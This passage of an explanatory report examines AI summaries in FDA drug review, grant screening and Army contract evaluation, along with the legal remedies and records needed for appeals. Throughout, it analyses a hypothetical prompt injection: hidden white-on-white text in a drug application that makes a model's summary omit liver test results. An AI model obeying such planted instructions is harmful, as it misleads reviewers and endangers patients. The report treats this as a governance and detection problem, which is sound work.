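| FDA | How its software extracts text, how often summaries omit known problems, and how much time reviewers have | Clean the files, test the system and leave time for checking |
| Model supplier | How readily the model follows planted instructions | Train and test the model, and warn customers about its weaknesses |

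The company is most to blame if it planted the instruction. If a contractor secretly planted it, the company is still responsible for what it submitted, since it could have compared the extracted text with the visible page first. A company that simply put the liver results in an obscure table is harder to judge, because it disclosed them but also knew better than anyone that they mattered.

The agency could have prevented more of the harm than the reviewer, because it controls every step between receiving the file and using the summary. It also sees many applications and can notice patterns that one reviewer would miss. People will be tempted to blame the reviewer, who was closest to the error, but the reviewer did not choose the software or the workload and could not see white text on a white page.

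CRANE's organisers knew of the general problem, since their slides for the call invited research on avoiding automation bias and keeping people in control. UKRI was further from the decision, but it could have set conditions on how CRANE used its money. It was also pressing for speed in its own grant assessment. Salmon reports that UKRI's chief executive told MPs the organisation had "gulped" at his target for faster processing. There is no evidence that this target caused CRANE's decision, but a funder that asks for faster decisions should expect some people to automate them.

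The supplier knows the model but usually doesn't know the file or how the customer uses the answer. Elsa has at least two suppliers, since Google provides the model and Deloitte built the system around it. A contract can divide the costs of a failure between them and the agency, but it can't transfer the agency's legal duty to decide.

In the United States, an injured patient would usually sue the drug's manufacturer, because federal agencies are largely immune from damages claims over policy judgements. In *Buckman* (2001), the Supreme Court barred state-law claims that a company had defrauded the FDA, leaving the federal government to punish that kind of deception. The FDA would mainly have to answer to Congress, its inspectors and, in some cases, a court reviewing the approval.

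### What a signature settles

Agencies often answer concerns about AI by saying that a person makes the decision. That person's signature identifies who had the authority to decide, but it is poor evidence that they examined the facts.

American courts faced this question long before language models. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about livestock market fees, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official had to consider the evidence, though subordinates could sift and analyse it first. Officials have relied on staff summaries ever since. When the case returned in 1941, the Court added that litigants should not normally question an official about how he reached a decision. Courts therefore usually assume that the official who signed a decision did the job properly, unless there is strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour.

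An agency's argument that a model is just another subordinate would hold for routine tasks, such as putting documents in order, but would be weaker for summaries. A staff member who writes a summary has read the file under a duty to the agency, can explain an omission, and can face discipline for hiding one. A model can generate an explanation when asked, but the explanation may not describe how the omission happened. If a hidden instruction caused the omission and is still in the prompt, it may affect the explanation too.

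The signer may also be several steps away from the model. The senior FDA official who approves the heart drug could truthfully say that no AI made the decision, even though a reviewer's report depended on a model's summary that omitted the liver tests. A useful statement of human oversight would therefore have to cover everyone whose findings the signer adopted.

### The TRAX dispute

A dispute over an Army contract involved the same gap between the person who signed the decision and the people who did the evaluation. TRAX International bid $420.0 million to provide support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico and lost to Southwest Range Services, which bid $449.4 million. TRAX took the case to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies and also hears disputes over federal contracts.

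According to GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), the Army assigned TRAX's proposal a weakness for planning to reassign existing staff by mirroring the range's organisational structure. TRAX objected that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and the Army conceded the mistake. GAO still denied the protest in May, because the official who chose the winner had listed the weakness but had not relied on it to explain the choice. The weakness also appeared in a part of the evaluation that carried less weight than another part.

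GAO's decision does not mention AI. TRAX made the alleged use of AI prominent in a complaint to the US Court of Federal Claims in late July, according to Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026). TRAX called the weakness a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board had checked. The Army has said that the deciding official did not use AI, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*. TRAX says the Army would not disclose whether the board used it, and that the official simply adopted the board's findings.

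The mistake is weak evidence that a model was involved, because a tired evaluator could also have taken a word from one section of a long proposal and applied it to another. If there is a record of how the board reached the finding, the Army could settle the question by disclosing it.

The court does not appear to have published an opinion in the case, so it has set no rule about AI in evaluation. Under GAO's reasoning, an agency can admit that a model made an error and still keep its decision if the bidder cannot show a reasonable possibility that the error affected the outcome. This is sensible for trivial mistakes, but an official may be influenced by a weakness wrongly attributed to a bid without mentioning it in the written explanation. The bidder would then find it very hard to prove that the error mattered.

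However, an agency can't protect itself by explaining very little. In January 2026 the same court blocked a different Army order because the technical evaluation lacked the explanation judges needed to review it (Perry, 2026, *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*). That case, *Eleit Technology v. United States*, did not concern AI, but its reasoning would apply equally to an evaluation whose only explanation was a model's score.

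Lawyers disagree mildly about how hard such cases will be to win. Ira Rushing, of the law firm Tully Rinckey, told Federal News Network that agencies now have to prove that a person meaningfully reviewed the AI's output. No ruling in the TRAX case goes that far, and according to the same report, no federal procurement rule specifically governs AI in bid evaluation. An industry lawyer quoted in *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (Washington Technology, 2026) expects more protests but thinks they could be hard to prove if agencies do not report their use of AI as "high-impact". GAO had already dismissed an AI allegation by another contractor, Salient CRGT, in January.

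If TRAX's case survives a motion to dismiss, TRAX may obtain internal records of the Army's AI use. Grant seekers and drug companies could cite a favourable ruling, but they could not bring the same kind of suit, because the law that lets losing bidders sue in this court covers procurement contracts, not ordinary research grants or drug approvals.

### Challenging a drug, grant or ethics decision in the United States

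A drug company that disagrees with a refusal can use the FDA's internal dispute process or ask for a formal hearing, and can take a final refusal to a federal appeals court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges ask whether the decision was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful, but do not repeat the scientific review. They judge the agency on the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers can't add new ones later. Under the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision, an agency also acts arbitrarily if it "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem".

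The approval of the heart drug might fail that test, because the reviewer never considered the nine patients. But the company has no reason to challenge an approval it wanted, and others can sue only if the approval injures them in a way the courts recognise. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that doctors who opposed the FDA's decisions on the abortion drug mifepristone could not sue, partly because they neither prescribed nor used it. Patients would have a stronger case for being allowed to sue, but they would first need to discover the omission.

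Appeals protect applicants from unfair refusals much better than they protect the public from manipulated approvals, because the applicant is the only party with full knowledge of the file and has no reason to appeal an approval.

Even a challenger with the right to sue might not see the model's summary. Courts normally review a record that the agency compiles, and agencies often leave out drafts and internal deliberations. The FDA could argue that Elsa's summary was only a working note. The judges would then see a finished safety review that didn't mention the liver or show why the reviewer had missed it.

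NIH applicants can appeal to the agency over bias, a conflict of interest, a lack of expertise among the reviewers, or a factual error that could have changed the outcome, but not merely because they disagree with the reviewers' scientific judgement. A model's misreading could count as a factual error if it appears in a written critique. An applicant who wins an appeal gets a new review but still has to compete for the money. Courts usually leave the choice between worthy projects to the funder.

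Ethics review has the clearest rule about who must decide. A properly constituted committee must vote on any study that needs full review, and the institution's officials cannot approve a study the committee has refused. The committee must give the investigator written reasons for a refusal and a chance to respond. It must also keep minutes recording attendance, votes and the basis for any changes it required.

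A model cannot satisfy these requirements because it is not a member. But the voting rule depends only on how many members attend and vote, not on what they have read. If members approved the migraine study after seeing only a misleading summary of its risks, they could comply with that rule while failing in their duty to judge whether the risks were reasonable, and the minutes would probably look normal.

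The rules leave more room for software in sorting. An experienced member can approve a low-risk study through the faster procedure, and the general federal regulations do not specify who must decide that a study is exempt. In 2015 the US government proposed an online tool that would have decided exemptions based on investigators' answers to questions, but it dropped the idea from the final rule in 2017. Like a language model that sorts applications, the tool would have depended on honest answers.

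### Automated decisions in Europe and Britain

European data protection law addresses human approval that is only a formality. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An institution might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on the score, even though the lenders formally made the decision.

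The same reasoning could cover a funder whose staff almost always follow a model's ranking. Nobody has established that it does, and a court would first have to accept that losing a grant affects the applicant as significantly as being refused credit. That argument is plausible for an early-career researcher whose salary depends on the grant.

Britain loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The act treats a decision as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". It permits most significant automated decisions, provided the affected person can learn about the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The act sets tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

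If CRANE's tool rejected proposals as reported, the applicants could argue that they were entitled to these safeguards. CRANE could reply that the tool assessed projects rather than people, although the applications included researchers' track records, or that missing out on a £50,000 pilot grant was not significant enough. The promised reassessment gives applicants much of what the act would require, so they may never need to test the argument in court.

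These laws protect individuals, so a drug company could not rely on them to contest an AI summary of its application and would have to use the ordinary rules on administrative decisions. For centrally authorised medicines in the EU, the European Commission takes the final decision on EMA's advice and must give reasons, which the company can challenge in the EU courts. In Britain, a court can review a public body's decision for unfairness or irrationality. Such review is less certain to extend to a university-led network distributing a research council's money.

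### Penalties for planted instructions

An applicant who lies to a US agency risks up to five years in prison under the federal false-statements law. The lie must be deliberate and material, meaning capable of influencing the decision. An instruction telling a model to call a drug's safety unremarkable is hard to prosecute as a lie, because a command is neither true nor false. Prosecutors might have a stronger case under the part of the law that forbids concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device".

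The company in the heart drug case would reply that it concealed nothing, because the nine patients were in the table. Prosecutors could answer that the company hid the instruction so that the reviewer would not see them. They would also have to prove who added the instruction and why. It would be hard to blame the company's managers if a contractor had secretly added it or if it had come with a copied journal article.

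In English law, the Fraud Act 2006 covers false representations submitted to a machine, so an applicant could not escape it by arguing that only software had read the text. But a prosecutor would still need to prove that the representation was untrue or misleading, and that the applicant acted dishonestly and intended to make a gain or cause a loss.

Regulators can act without a criminal conviction. Under a policy from 1991, the FDA can suspend its scientific review of a company's pending applications when a pattern of untrue statements or similar conduct makes the data unreliable. It can also begin proceedings to withdraw an approval if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. These powers are better suited to false data than to hidden instructions, although finding a hidden instruction would give the FDA good reason to check the rest of the file.

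Investigators who repeatedly or deliberately give the FDA or a sponsor false information can lose the right to receive experimental drugs. An ethics committee can suspend a study it approved. This is probably the most useful immediate response to a misleading protocol because it protects participants before anyone has proved intent.

A finding of research misconduct can lead to a ban on further federal grants, but the usual definition of misconduct does not clearly cover hidden instructions. Civil law also allows the government to recover up to three times its losses from false claims in the visible application. In 2019 Duke University agreed to pay $112.5 million to settle allegations under this law that it had used falsified research data in grant applications and progress reports. The law would be harder to apply to a hidden instruction in an otherwise truthful proposal.

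If funders banned planted instructions in their application terms, they could reject an application that contained them without proving fraud. They should still let the applicant respond first, since a file converter or an innocent contributor may have added the text.

### The record an appeal needs

Suppose CRANE's tool had rejected a proposal for exceeding the £50,000 limit because it treated the project's full cost of £62,500 as the amount requested. CRANE's rules allowed a full cost of £62,500 and would fund 80% of it, which is £50,000. An applicant who saw the reason for the rejection could quickly point out the error, but one who received only a low score or a standard rejection letter would not know what to contest.

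The applicant in this example needs to know that a tool screened out the application, what text it received, what output it gave and whether anyone checked that output. For a long file, the record also has to include which passages the software selected. If the institution keeps the prompt and the exact version of the model, an investigator can try to repeat the result. A signed evaluation record would make later alterations easier to detect.

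CRANE committed to keeping a record of its decision-making until March 2030. The call document does not specify whether the record includes the tool's inputs and outputs. A record of only the panel meeting would be little help to people whose proposals never reached the panel.

Someone who suspects that a competitor manipulated a model can't easily check, because the evidence is in the competitor's file, and funders and regulators can't simply hand over confidential research plans or trade secrets. An independent auditor could examine the successful applications, rerun the model on a sample with any hidden text removed, and report whether the outcomes change. To detect manipulation in the visible text, the auditor would also need experts to read the original documents.

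Public records allow a weaker check. When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it publishes much of its review, including disagreements within the review team. Outside scientists can compare this with published trials and safety reports. They might notice that the review never discusses the liver, but they usually would not have the company's full study reports.

In 2025 the FDA began publishing the letters in which it declines to approve drugs, first for products it had since approved and then for others. Before that, outsiders depended heavily on the companies' own accounts. In 2015, Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 such letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases contained only 14% of the points in the letters.

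The FDA publishes the letters under a policy that it can pause, whereas EU law requires EMA to publish information about refusals and the reasons for them. If the FDA paused publication, outsiders would find it harder to see whether the agency had objected to a problem in one drug and overlooked a similar problem in another. Publication also shows companies which weaknesses reviewers notice, and a dishonest company could use the letters to decide what to play down. That risk seems smaller than the benefit, since large companies already have their own letters and experienced consultants.

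NIH sends all applicants their critiques, but it includes a summary of the committee's discussion only if the committee discussed the application. As committees discuss fewer applications, fewer applicants learn whether anybody questioned a doubtful claim in a critique. NIH's proposal to report results in broad categories would also hide how close a suspected error came to losing an applicant the grant. NIH publishes abstracts of funded projects but not their critiques, so a rival cannot check whether a winning proposal received praise that its contents did not support.
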